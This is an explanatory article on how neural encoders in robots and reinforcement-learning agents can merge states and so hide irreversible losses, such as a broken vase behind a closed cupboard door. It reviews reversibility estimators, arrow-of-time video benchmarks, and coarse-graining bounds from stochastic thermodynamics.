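# How learned state representations can hide irreversible losses

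## States, observations and losses that leave no trace in the embedding

A robot or software agent that learns from cameras or other sensors usually relies on a neural network to compress each observation into a much shorter list of numbers. The agent then uses that list to plan, choose actions and check them for safety. Compression makes learning from images practical, but it discards information, sometimes including the only sign that the agent has broken, used up or erased something. Any later judgment based on the list will then be made as if the loss had not happened.

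Work on the problem comes mostly from robotics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. A single example, a small accident, is enough to introduce the few terms both fields use.

### A vase in a cupboard

Suppose a household robot is putting plates away and its arm breaks a vase at the back of a cupboard. The camera records the shards for about a second before the robot shuts the door. The camera then shows the same closed wooden door as before the robot started. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a similar accident without the cupboard door, in which a robot knocks over a vase because it stands in the way of a box, and the robot's reward covers only the box.

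The *state* is everything about the world that affects what can happen next, whether or not the agent can sense it. The condition of the vase is part of the state because it determines what anyone who opens the door will find. The *observation* is what the sensors deliver at one moment, here a single camera image. *Partial observability* means that an observation does not determine the state. The vase is partially observable here because, with the door closed, the camera image is the same whether the vase is whole or broken.

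The *encoder* is the network that compresses observations, and the *embedding*, or latent, is the list of numbers it produces. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) uses the term *world model* for an encoder together with a predictor, a second network that predicts how embeddings change under actions. A planner can use the predictor to try out a sequence of actions before the robot moves.

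*State aliasing* occurs when two different states receive the same embedding. If $s$ is the state, $g$ the sensors and $E$ the encoder, the embedding is $z = E(g(s))$. The *fiber* of $z$ is the set of all states that share it, $\{s : E(g(s)) = z\}$. The fiber of the closed-door embedding includes states in which the vase is whole, states in which it is broken, and many others, such as those in which the shelf was always empty. Anything a program computes from the embedding alone is the same for every state in the fiber.

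### Where the difference disappears

A sensor turns a state into an observation, and an encoder turns the observation into an embedding. A difference between two states can be lost at either step. In *sensor aliasing*, the two states produce identical observations, as with the cupboard's wooden door. If the door is glass, the shards appear in the picture as a few pale pixels near the bottom of one pane, but an encoder trained on many thousands of kitchen images may still map the pictures with and without shards to the same embedding. This is *encoder aliasing*, in which the observations differ but the encoder drops the difference. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose representation lacks the colour of the stoplight ahead. This is encoder aliasing if the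 camera recorded the colour. The extreme case is representation collapse, in which the encoder maps different observations to nearly identical embeddings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes collapse as a key challenge for some training methods.

What can be done about a loss depends on whether the encoder dropped it or the observation never contained it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives the reason in half of a short proposition, which states that if $g(s) = g(s')$, then $E(g(s)) = E(g(s'))$ for any encoder $E$. This follows because the encoder receives only the observation and returns the same output whenever the input is the same. A second, separately trained encoder can therefore recover what the first one dropped, but not what the observation lacked. A better encoder solves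 the problem behind the glass door, but behind the wooden door the robot needs another sensor, a reason to open the door, or some record of the images it took earlier.

That last remedy makes the distinction a little less clear. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists three causes of state aliasing: an observation that is insufficient, a model that compresses away a critical feature, and a model that fails to integrate history. The third can be a problem with either the sensor or the encoder, depending on what the encoder takes as input. If it takes only the current frame, the second in which the shards were visible can't affect the embedding, so this is sensor aliasing. If it takes the last few hundred frames, the relevant observation is the whole sequence, and the two sequences differ because only one contains shards. If the embeddings are still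 equal, the encoder is at fault.

Aliasing can also be temporary. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) is about checks that read the embedding and block actions judged unsafe. It calls two starting states *indistinguishable* only if they lead to the same embeddings at every later moment under the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The whole vase and the broken one share a fiber while the cupboard door is shut, but their embeddings differ when the robot next opens it. If the policy never opens the cupboard again, the two states stay indistinguishable, although opening it would separate them.

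### How much merging is too much

An encoder has to merge some inputs to compress much, so some aliasing is intended. How much to allow depends on what the embedding is for. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set the strictest standard. One of their conditions for a *faithful* world model is "state sufficiency", which requires that equal embeddings mean equal states once the encoder has enough past observations to work from. Every fiber then holds a single state. Few people would want this for a kitchen robot, because its embedding would have to distinguish states that differ only in the position of a crumb.

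Rakelly and colleagues use a much weaker criterion, under which a representation is sufficient if any two states it merges have the same best policy under the rewards in question. This is sensible for choosing actions but too weak for noticing losses. If the reward depends only on plates, the best way to put away the next plate may well be the same whether the vase is whole or broken, so a representation that merges those two states meets the criterion. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a feature's irrelevance to reward is no evidence of its irrelevance to safety. Judging a loss requires a criterion of intermediate strength: fibers may be large, but none should contain both the world before the loss and the world after it.

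### Perceptual aliasing in the 1990s

Aliasing is much older than learned encoders. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) named it *perceptual aliasing* in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. Their program manipulated coloured blocks. To keep its input small, they gave it two markers, each of which pointed to one object at a time. The input was a 20-bit vector containing the properties of the marked objects and a few facts about the scene. Two different arrangements of blocks could produce the same vector when the markers pointed to parts of the scene that looked alike.

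A toy problem shows the damage. In a corridor of eight states with the reward at the far end, the best policy is to move right every time. If the third and sixth states are merged, the agent learns a single value (its estimate of the reward to come) for both. This value settles between their true values, so it is too high for the third state, which is further from the goal. An agent that has just passed the third state then has a reason to turn back towards it. The agent fails to find the best policy, and drifts away from that policy even if it starts with it.

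*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) gives the example of a robot that can only see forward. The robot should back up if there is a battery charger behind it, but the view in front does not reveal whether there is. Chrisman's solution was to learn a probabilistic model that tracks things currently out of sight. The general tool for this is the *belief state*, a probability distribution over states given all past observations and actions.

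In *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (1993), Andrew McCallum proposed that an agent split one internal state into two only when the split helps it predict utility, meaning future reward. This keeps the memory as small as the task allows, but a broken vase that never reduces reward would never get an internal state of its own. McCallum's later *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* gives a still useful list of causes of incomplete perception: occlusion, restricted range, a bounded field of view and limited attention.

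These methods addressed wrong choices of action, which showed up as lost reward. They did not address irreversible loss, though McCallum noted that guessing in aliased states may be too dangerous where a wrong action does harm. Current systems still face the problem of aliased states. *Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (2025) gives the example of two positions in a maze that can look the same in a single frame. In Whitehead and Ballard's formal model, the designer fixes the mapping from world to internal state and learning adjusts only behaviour, whereas today's encoders learn the mapping too.

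*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the change from specified to learned state variables as a move from known unknowns to unknown unknowns. In classical control, an engineer names the state variables, such as position and temperature. If no sensor measures temperature, the system can still keep an uncertain estimate of it. A world model infers its variables from data, so if the data never revealed temperature, the model may have no variable for it and no way to represent uncertainty about it.

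### Four kinds of loss

An *irrecoverable loss* is a change that no available sequence of actions can undo in the respect that matters. Four kinds recur, and different kinds of aliasing tend to hide them.

Unobserved damage happens in front of the sensors but does not change their readings. In one of the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must keep it from going above 72°C. An infrared camera measures the heat directly, but a robot with only an ordinary colour camera has to judge it from appearance. Letting the pan cool does not undo any burning. The usual cause of this kind of loss is sensor aliasing, where different states produce the same observation. The aliasing is seldom complete, because overheated wax has often visibly melted as well. Kim and colleagues found that training the world model with infrared data made the robot safer even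 when it had only colour images at run time. Some of the improvement may come from extra caution, since the robot also became more conservative, but the result suggests that the colour images contained more information about temperature than the original encoder kept.

An opaque bottle from the same laboratory, which may be full of rice or empty, can illustrate a depleted resource. Kim and colleagues used it to study spills, which a camera records well enough once the rice is on the plate. But if the robot empties the bottle out of frame and puts it back, the picture does not change. This is sensor aliasing, and a tactile sensor like the one the researchers also fitted to the robot's finger can help. With a fuel gauge, the needle is visible in the image, perhaps three pixels wide. If the embedding is the same for a full tank and an empty one, the encoder has discarded the difference.

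The vase is an example of a destroyed object that is out of view. The aliasing is sensor aliasing almost by definition, at least for an encoder that takes one frame at a time. Unlike in the bottle example, the robot needs no new hardware to tell whether the object is intact. It could open the door and look with the camera it already has, just as Chrisman's robot could find its charger by turning round, but nothing in the current embedding gives it a reason to look.

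With physical damage, a bigger loss often makes a bigger change in the image. Erased information has no such connection, and the only visible sign that a year's work is gone can take up less of the screen than the clock. Suppose a software agent that works from screenshots saves an empty document over the only copy of a report, under the same file name. The folder window shows the same icon and name as before, and only the size column has changed, from 84 KB to 0 KB, a few dozen pixels on a screen of about two million. While that window is open, the loss is in the observation, and encoder aliasing is the likelier way for it to disappear. Once the window closes, or if the size column was never displayed, the loss becomes a case of sensor aliasing, as with the vase.

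### The degree of reversibility

"Cannot be undone" needs a definition that a program could in principle compute. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, supply one. The *degree of reversibility* of an action is the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to a state after taking the action in it:

$$\varphi(s,a) = \sup_{\pi}\; p_{\pi}\big(s \text{ occurs again after time } t \;\big|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big)$$

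Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, $\pi$ ranges over policies, and "sup" takes the best value any policy can achieve. A version $\varphi_K$ counts only returns within $K$ steps, which matters when an action can be undone in theory but not in the time available. An action is reversible if $\varphi = 1$ and irreversible if $\varphi = 0$. These are the only possible values in a deterministic environment, but chance allows values in between. For example, if the best available repair works three times in ten and ruins the object otherwise, $\varphi = 0.3$.

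The definition of reversibility is based on the best policy, so an action counts as reversible even if the agent would never actually reverse it. The definition also requires a return to exactly the same state. Read literally, this makes nearly everything irreversible, since the robot's battery has drained a little in the meantime and its joints have worn. This is why the definition of a loss includes the qualification "in the respect that matters", which requires someone to decide which features of the state count.

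The formula is also defined over states, which the agent does not have access to. If the robot's whole errand, from closed door to closed door, is treated as a single action, its degree of reversibility over states is 0, because no policy available to the robot can restore the vase. Computed over embeddings instead, it is 1, because the errand ends at the same closed-door embedding it started from. Grinsztajn and colleagues' own method for learning reversibility from experience, a precedence estimator that predicts which of two observations came first, also learns only from observations.

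## How agents learn from experience which actions can be undone

The degree of reversibility is hard to compute directly because it depends on the best possible repair after every action, and finding that repair requires a good model of how the world works. Several methods instead use the sequence of observations that every agent already produces. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls and shatters is always on the table first and in pieces later. A ball bounces back to roughly where it started, so two moments picked at random are as likely to show it low and then high as high and then low. If two states only ever appear in one order, something probably prevents the reverse.

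### Guessing which observation came first

Grinsztajn and colleagues turned this idea into a training procedure that needs no rewards or labels. The program picks two observations from a trajectory, the recorded sequence of one run. The two must lie within a fixed window of time steps, because moments far apart tend to be either trivial or impossible to order. The program shuffles the pair and records the true order. A twin network, which is one encoder applied separately to each observation, produces two embeddings. A further network takes both embeddings and outputs the probability that the first observation came earlier. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the error between this output and the true order.

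After many training pairs, the output is close to 0 or 1 for observations that occur in only one order and close to 0.5 for those that occur in both. To judge a transition, the program feeds in the observations from before and after it. If the estimated probability that the first precedes the second is above a chosen threshold, the program treats the transition as irreversible.

An agent's habits can cause the classifier to label reversible actions as irreversible. If a robot always visits the kitchen before the hall, its records contain no trip from hall to kitchen, so the classifier will treat the walk from kitchen to hall as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues assume that this problem is limited because the agent's habits change as it learns and its training encourages some randomness in its choices.

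### What a low score proves

For a policy $\pi$, the *precedence* of two states is the probability that $s'$ comes after $s$, given that both occur in the same trajectory $\tau$:

$$\psi_\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_t=s,\;s_{t'}=s'}\big[\mathbf{1}_{t'>t}\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if $t'$ is later than $t$ and 0 otherwise. The *empirical reversibility* of an action applies this to the state $s'$ that the action leads to, which may depend on chance:

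$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(s,a)}\big[\psi_\pi(s',s)\big]$$

In words, this is how often the original state turns up after the new one. An action from which the agent never comes back scores 0. If the agent keeps going back and forth between the two states, the score is about one half. Theorem 2 of the paper connects this score to $\varphi_\pi(s,a)$, the true probability of return if the agent keeps following $\pi$:

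$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; \frac{\varphi_\pi(s,a)}{2}$$

The true probability is therefore at most twice the score. If the score is 0.01, the agent returns at most 2% of the time. If the score is 0.5, the upper bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. A low score can therefore prove that an action is close to irreversible under the policy, but no score can prove that an action is reversible.

A high precedence score can be badly misleading. Suppose every run starts at the foot of an icy slope. One attempt in a hundred gets the agent up to a ledge, and the rest end permanently in a crevasse. Stepping off the ledge always returns the agent to the foot, so its chance of reaching the ledge again is 1%. But precedence counts only runs that contain both places. In those runs the agent alternates between them (foot, ledge, foot), so the ledge comes after the foot in exactly half of the pairs.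 Stepping off the ledge therefore scores 0.5, the same as a step the agent can always undo, because most of the failed climbs are left out of the calculation.

Low scores have a limit too. They describe the agent's own policy, whereas the degree of reversibility depends on the best policy. An agent that never picks up a mop will never see a wet floor become dry again, even if it could mop it. Grinsztajn and colleagues close this gap for agents that choose every action in every state with at least some probability $\rho$. For those agents,

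$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; \frac{\rho^K}{2}\,\varphi_K(s,a)$$

so a score below $\rho^K/2$ rules out a guaranteed return within $K$ steps. Unfortunately, this bound shrinks very fast. One position in their experiments, from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, takes 17 moves to undo. For a player choosing at random among four moves, $\rho$ is 0.25 and the bound is about 3 in 100 billion. Nobody could rely on a trained network to tell a score that small from zero. In practice, then, the method depends on whether the scores are a good guide, which only experiments can settle.

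### Penalties and vetoes

Grinsztajn and colleagues use the scores in two ways. Reversibility-Aware Exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the reward when a transition looks too hard to reverse, but the agent can still make the transition if the reward outweighs the penalty. Reversibility-Aware Control (RAC) blocks actions that score below a threshold. It scores each action before the agent takes it, using another network trained on the precedence estimator's output, and redraws from the policy until an action scores above the threshold. RAC's thresholds are on the scale of empirical reversibility, where a freely reversible action scores 0.5.

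Their simplest test is Cartpole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The researchers removed the usual reward of one point per time step and trained PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on the RAE penalty alone. The agent still learned to balance the pole for 200 steps, the maximum. In a harder version that lasts up to 50,000 steps, they trained the estimator only on random play, in which the pole fell after about 20 steps on average. They then used RAC to block moves by an agent that acted at random. Ferret reports that with a threshold of 0.4 this agent reached the full 50,000 steps, while two conventional learners, DQN and M-DQN, reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The result is impressive, but Cartpole suits the method unusually well because the task is almost entirely to avoid what is hard to undo.

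The researchers tested RAE and RAC in Turf, a small world they built to measure side effects. The agent has to reach a goal across a lawn, and any grass it steps on turns brown permanently. The reward does not penalize this. Ordinary PPO walked across the grass, while PPO with RAE learned to follow a stone path. With RAC, using an estimator trained beforehand on random walks and a threshold of 0.2, the agent spoiled no grass at any point in training, but it took longer to learn the route.

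In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Ferret estimates that about 1% of actions are irreversible, which gives the classifier few examples to learn from. Adding RAE to IMPALA, another learning algorithm, improved its performance on a set of 1,000 levels, and the combined agent consistently solved all of them. Ferret also estimates that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible push, for instance because a target is next to a wall. The penalty evidently still allowed the agent to make those pushes, whereas a veto on every irreversible action would have made these levels impossible to solve.

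### A number that rises with every broken vase

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, had taken a related approach two years earlier. Instead of comparing pairs of observations, they assign each state a single number, the *h-potential*, and train it to increase over time. With one of the penalties they propose, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t))^2\big]$$

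where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the agent crosses between two states equally often in each direction, the rises and falls cancel in the first term. Any difference between the two values then only adds to the penalty, so they become equal. A step that happens in one direction only gains from a rise every time. In the simplest case, the best size for that rise is $1/(2\lambda)$, the same for each such step.

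The researchers tested this on a 7 by 7 grid containing an agent, a goal and some vases, which disappear when the agent enters their squares. A network trained only on random walks learned a potential that jumped each time the agent destroyed a vase and otherwise stayed level as the agent moved around. The jumps were of similar height, so the potential in effect counted the broken vases. A precedence classifier is less suited to counting because it outputs a probability, which cannot go above 1. The jumps remained visible when the researchers added random noise to the state. In Sokoban, the potential rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

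Rahaman and colleagues chose random walks deliberately. They give the example of a master of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, in whose records broken vases come before whole ones. A potential trained on those records would rise with each repair, so broken vases would get lower values than whole ones. Random actions almost never repair anything, which makes them a better guide to the environment itself. But they also rarely get far in a large environment, and Grinsztajn and colleagues object to the method for this reason. They train their own estimator alongside the agent, so its data includes whatever states the agent becomes able to reach.

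A jump in the h-potential is evidence of a loss, but a constant potential does not prove that everything can be undone. Rahaman and colleagues warn that two states can have equal potentials without any route between them. The precedence score has much the same limitation.

### Asking a person, or counting returns

An agent can also learn which states are reversible by asking a person. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, built a system called PAINT for agents that practise on their own and sometimes get stuck, such as a robot arm that has pushed an object off the table. A person resets the scene and labels some of the recorded states as reversible or irreversible, where reversible means that the agent could still get back by itself. The person doesn't need to label every state, because a stuck agent stays stuck until someone helps, so each recording has at most one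 point where reversible states end and irreversible ones begin. The program finds that point by asking about the middle state, then the middle of the half that must contain the change, and so on, which takes about 17 questions for a recording of 100,000 steps.

A classifier trained on these labels then estimates whether the current state is reversible, and the agent requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. Xie and colleagues tested this in four simulated tasks. In a maze with trenches, the agent needed an average of 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. A simulated running robot that can flip onto its back needed about 8,700 labels, compared with 3 million for a method that checks every step. In the two object-handling tasks, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, about one per 25,000 steps. RAE needed significantly more, even with a similar rule for requesting resets. This suggests that a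 few thousand labels from a person helped much more than inferring reversibility from order alone.

Even with the labels, the classifier still made errors. In the maze, it marked everything except the route to the goal as irreversible, including areas the agent could easily have left. This did no harm, since the agent had no need to enter those areas. The opposite error is more serious. Xie and colleagues note that if irreversible states appear only late in training, the classifier may mistake them for reversible ones, and the agent then continues for a long time without asking for help.

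The most literal method is to wait and see whether the agent returns to the state it left. The algorithm in *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) keeps a list of recent state-action pairs, each with a deadline $K$ steps ahead. A pair scores 1 if the agent returns to exactly the same state before the deadline, and 0 otherwise. A running average of these scores estimates the probability of return, and the algorithm penalizes the agent for actions with a low estimate. It also rolls the agent back to its previous state when an action's outcome looks much worse than expected.

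In CliffWalking, a grid where the agent loses 100 points for stepping off a cliff, falls decreased from 2.2 per episode to 0.004. In a taxi game, illegal pick-ups and drop-offs decreased from 110 per episode to 0.07. But when Sorstkins and colleagues tested the components separately, the rollback accounted for all of the improvement. With only the reversibility penalty, the agent did slightly worse than one with neither component, averaging −427.5 points against −399.8 in CliffWalking and −1,686 against −1,653 in the taxi game. The researchers attribute this to frequent resets and moves that leave the agent where it was. For example, a fall in CliffWalking sends the agent back to the start, so the fall can itself count as a return.

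Rollback is also the part that transfers least well to the physical world, because a simulator can restore the previous state on command and a robot cannot. Counting exact returns works with the 48 squares of CliffWalking or the 500 states of the taxi game, but it is hard to apply to camera images because two images are almost never identical pixel for pixel.

### Every loss was in view

In each of these tests, the estimator receives the relevant detail as input, whether that is the leaning pole, the brown grass, the box against the wall, the missing vase, the robot on its back or the taxi's position. The worlds are also small and simple. A vase takes up one of 49 squares, a much larger share of the input than a few pale shards behind a glass cupboard door.

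None of these four papers reports, in its main text, a test on a loss that the agent's sensors cannot detect. Rahaman and colleagues come closest when they remark that a damped pendulum has a direction of time because its state leaves out the microscopic processes behind friction. The experiments therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that the order of events is often enough to find a loss when the loss changes the observation and nothing changes it back. They provide no evidence about the vase behind the wooden door, where the score may be the same as if nothing had happened.

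### Telling forward from backward in video

Each estimator so far learned about one small environment from scratch. A model trained on large amounts of video, which include many examples of things falling, spilling and breaking, might recognise an irreversible event without trial and error. One way to test this is to show the model a short clip, played either forwards or backwards, and ask it which direction the clip is playing.

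Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, built a benchmark for this called AoT-PsyPhyBENCH (AoT is short for "arrow of time"). They started from an earlier study in which ten people judged 360 three-second clips played forwards and backwards. They kept 212 clips of motions on which people largely agreed, such as falling, exploding, cutting and walking forwards, and left out back-and-forth motions. People were right 89.2% of the time on this set. The selection raises that figure somewhat, since their accuracy was 77.6% with the back-and-forth clips included.

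The models did barely better than chance. GPT-4.1 scored highest without examples or special settings, at 60.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 61.1% with its reasoning set to low. More reasoning made Gemini slightly worse, and giving GPT-4.1 every frame of the video raised its score by only half a point. Most models also tended to answer "forward", and GPT-4o did so for 87% of clips. This bias is a problem for detecting losses, because a model that accepts a clip of a shattered glass reassembling itself as playing forward has not recognised that shattering is irreversible.

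Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, found a similar result a few months earlier on their benchmark, AoTBench. Nearly all the open models they tested each gave the same answer for every clip. They trained three of these models with a reward for responding differently to a clip and its reversal. Qwen2-VL-7B improved to 69% and 73% on two sets of clips, but the other two models gained less than six points on either set.

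Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, found where video-language models lose the information. These models have a video encoder, a language model, and a module connecting them. The researchers froze several encoders and trained a small classifier on each one's embeddings, using the same benchmark as Matta and colleagues.

| System | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.2% | Matta and colleagues |
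| GPT-4.1, no examples | 60.1% | Matta and colleagues |
| GPT-5, no examples | 56.1% | Matta and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, low reasoning | 61.1% | Matta and colleagues |
| DINOv2 (encodes frames one at a time), trained classifier | 50.0% | Han and colleagues |
| V-JEPA (encodes frames together), trained classifier | 88.8% | Han and colleagues |
| InternVideo2 before language alignment, trained classifier | 81.1% | Han and colleagues |
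| InternVideo2 after language alignment, trained classifier | 49.5% | Han and colleagues |
| Video-language model trained on the task | 98.1% | Han and colleagues |

The embeddings of V-JEPA, a video encoder, contained enough information about the direction of time to match the human score almost exactly. InternVideo2's final embeddings also contained this information until further training to align them with text removed it, although the encoder's middle layers still had it. A common type of module for connecting an encoder to a language model also destroyed the information. This is closely related to encoder aliasing, because a learned stage dropped information that was present in the video. Han and colleagues got a complete model to 98.1%, well above the human score, by using a suitable encoder, a connector that preserved the sequence of frames, and training on reversed clips. The GPT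 and Gemini scores in the table are for 2025 models, so they don't show what current models can do.

Even a model that could always detect reversed video clips would not necessarily know which actions can be undone. A reversed clip of a pedestrian looks wrong because people rarely walk backwards, but the pedestrian can turn round and go back. A precedence estimator avoids this particular confusion by comparing two separate observations without using the movement between them.

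Some everyday actions come in natural opposites, such as opening and closing a door, so researchers can film both without reversing a video. Bagad and Zisserman (2025), in *Chirality in Action*, call these *chiral* actions and collected 110 groups from three video datasets. For each group, they trained a linear classifier on a model's embeddings to tell the two actions apart. With embeddings averaged over the whole clip, V-JEPA scored 80.4%, 67.4% and 56.4% on the three datasets, where chance is 50%. Their own method, LiFT, which summarises how the embedding changes from frame to frame, scored 86.6%, 75.5% and 69.5%. They describe people as recognising such actions effortlessly but give no human score.

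In their breakdown by type of change, V-JEPA's embeddings separated opposite actions 96% of the time when an object moved left or right, but only 66% when the object's own condition changed and 62% when the number of objects changed. LiFT did better on the last two, at 81% and 72%, but worse on sideways movement. Losses such as a broken or missing vase are changes of condition or number, so V-JEPA was weakest on the changes that matter most for detecting losses.

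## Why merging states makes actions look reversible

An estimator that works on embeddings can only check whether an embedding returns. If an encoder gives the states before and after a loss the same embedding, that embedding returns even though what was lost does not. For estimates that count returns, a short proof shows that the resulting error always overstates reversibility.

### A return to a state is also a return to its embedding

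The argument is a short derivation from the definitions. Let $e(s) = E(g(s))$ be the embedding of state $s$. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and is back in $s$ at some later time. The same state always gives the same embedding, so the embedding is back at $e(s)$ too. Every run that contains a return to the state therefore contains a return to the embedding, and for any policy the first is at most as probable as the second. Taking the highest probability over a fixed class of policies $\Pi$ keeps the order:

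$$\varphi^{\Pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \varphi_{e}^{\Pi}(s,a)$$

Here $\varphi_e$ is the degree of reversibility when any return to $e(s)$ counts. The inequality also holds if only returns within $K$ steps count. The derivation doesn't depend on the environment or on how the encoder was trained. In the cupboard example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, which is the largest possible gap.

Both sides of the inequality have to use the same class of policies. Suppose an action drops a robot at random into one of two corridors that look identical. The way back is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and a wrong turn ends in a pit. A policy that uses the full state always gets back, but one that uses only the current image gets back half the time. With full-state policies on the left side of the inequality and image-only policies on the right side, the values would be 1 and 0.5, and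 the inequality would fail.

Some of this inflation is useful, because an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. If the encoder drops battery charge, a robot's walk across the kitchen counts as reversible, which is what most people would want. The inequality holds for both the walk and the broken vase, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

More experience doesn't correct the overestimate either. The running average that Sorstkins and colleagues use settles near the true probability of return if the agent's behaviour is stable and it tries each action often enough. The same average computed on embeddings would settle just as reliably, but on the higher probability.

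### The cupboard, frame by frame

A precedence estimator uses order instead of counting returns, so it needs a separate calculation. Suppose the camera takes eleven frames of the errand. Between frames 4 and 5, the robot opens the door, reaches in with a plate and breaks the vase. Between frames 5 and 6, it shuts the door.

| Frames | Full state | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Vase whole, door closed | Closed door |
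| 5 | Vase broken, shards in view | Shards |
| 6 to 10 | Vase broken, door closed | Closed door |

The score for the step from frame 4 to frame 5 is the share of pairs in which the earlier situation comes after the shards. On full states, five pairs match the shards with a whole vase behind a closed door. The whole vase never comes after the shards, so the score is 0. On embeddings, the shards are paired with all ten frames that show the closed door, five from before the shards and five from after. The score is 5/10, or 0.5, the same as for a step the agent can freely undo. With the threshold of 0.2 that Grinsztajn and colleagues used in their lawn experiment, their veto would block the step on full states but allow it on embeddings.

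The 0.5 is an average of two scores. The score is 0 when the shards are paired with the whole vase, and 1 when they are paired with the broken vase behind the closed door, because that closed door always comes later than the shards. Merging the states pools these two groups of pairs, so the broken vase is counted as a return of the whole one.

The veto can fail even when the closed-door frames are not split evenly around the accident. With $m$ closed-door frames before the accident and $n$ after, the score is $n/(m+n)$. If $m$ is 5, one closed-door frame afterwards gives 0.17, which the veto still blocks, but two give 0.29, which it allows. A robot that keeps working after the accident soon records two. In practice the method also limits training pairs to a window of $w$ time steps, so if the door stays closed for $w$ frames on each side of the accident, the score is exactly 0.5 however long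 the recording is.

Treating the errand as one action, from frame 4 to frame 6, gives the same result more directly. The network then receives the same embedding twice, so its input is identical in either order and its best output is 0.5.

### What the best possible classifier could learn

The limit applies to any estimator that learns from order, however large its network. Let $P(x,x')$ be the share of consecutive pairs in the records in which $x$ comes first and $x'$ second. Swapping the members of every pair gives a second collection, in which the same pair has the share $P(x',x)$. An order classifier has to say which collection a pair came from, and the best answer depends only on the ratio of the two shares. Ji, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying nonequilibrium degrees of freedom in high-dimensional stochastic systems*, train a classifier of this kind. They use the fact that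 the logarithm of the ratio, averaged over pairs in their true order, is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart:

$$D = \sum_{x,x'} P(x,x')\,\ln\frac{P(x,x')}{P(x',x)}$$

$D$ is zero if every pair occurs equally often in both orders, and grows as the order becomes more one-sided.

The *data processing inequality* is a theorem that applying the same function to two collections of data cannot increase the divergence between them. An encoder is a function, so $D$ computed on embeddings is never larger than $D$ computed on states. For accuracy, this is because a classifier given the full states can run the encoder on them and then apply the best classifier for embeddings, so the best accuracy on states is at least as high.

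A few invented numbers show how much can disappear. Suppose the records of many errands contain these 20 steps:

| Step | Count |
|---|---|
| Whole vase behind closed door, then shards in view | 9 |
| Shards in view, then whole vase behind closed door (someone replaced it) | 1 |
| Shards in view, then broken vase behind closed door | 9 |
| Broken vase behind closed door, then shards in view | 1 |

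On full states, a classifier that picks the more common order is right 90% of the time, and $D$ is about 1.76. After merging, ten steps lead each way between the closed door and the shards, so the best possible accuracy is 50% and $D$ is 0. A bigger network or more recordings of the same kind would not change either figure.

Even with full information, random thermal jostling can leave the direction of time uncertain, but this hardly matters for objects of household size. In *Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time*, Seif, Hafezi and Jarzynski (2019) trained networks to tell forward from backward recordings of simulated microscopic systems. The best possible confidence depends only on the dissipated work, meaning the work spent beyond the change in the system's free energy. Their formula gives 73% confidence when the dissipated work equals the typical energy of thermal jostling ($k_BT$),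 and over 99% when it is five times as much. Their networks closely matched the formula. A breaking vase dissipates vastly more than that, so random jostling can't explain why a classifier fails to order the frames.

### The same bound in the physics of small systems

The inequality is well established in stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of systems small enough for random jolts to matter. For a system in a steady state, the divergence between forward and reversed recordings is proportional to *entropy production*, the standard measure of how irreversible a process is. Instruments usually record only some of the variables, and physicists call the resulting loss of detail *coarse-graining*, which corresponds to merging states.

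Gomez-Marin, Parrondo and Van den Broeck (2008), in *Lower bounds on dissipation upon coarse graining*, give a proof that fits on one line. Split each recording into an observed part $x$ and a hidden part $y$. Then

$$D(x,y) = D(x) + \big\langle D(y \mid x)\big\rangle$$

where the last term is the divergence that remains in the hidden part once the observed part is known, averaged over recordings. A divergence is never negative, so $D(x)$ is at most the full value. The proof makes no assumption about how the system moves. *CYNAR* (2026), which presents a recent estimator of entropy production, derives a similar result for systems in which only some components are observable.

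Esposito (2011), in *Stochastic thermodynamics under coarse-graining*, accounts for the missing entropy production by grouping microscopic states into "macrostates" and splitting the total into three parts. The first comes from movement between macrostates, which an observer can still record. The second comes from changes inside a macrostate, such as a vase falling off its shelf behind the closed door. The third arises because one visible change can happen in several hidden ways, as when the door opens on a whole vase or on a broken one. Since none of the parts can be negative, leaving any of them out gives an underestimate.

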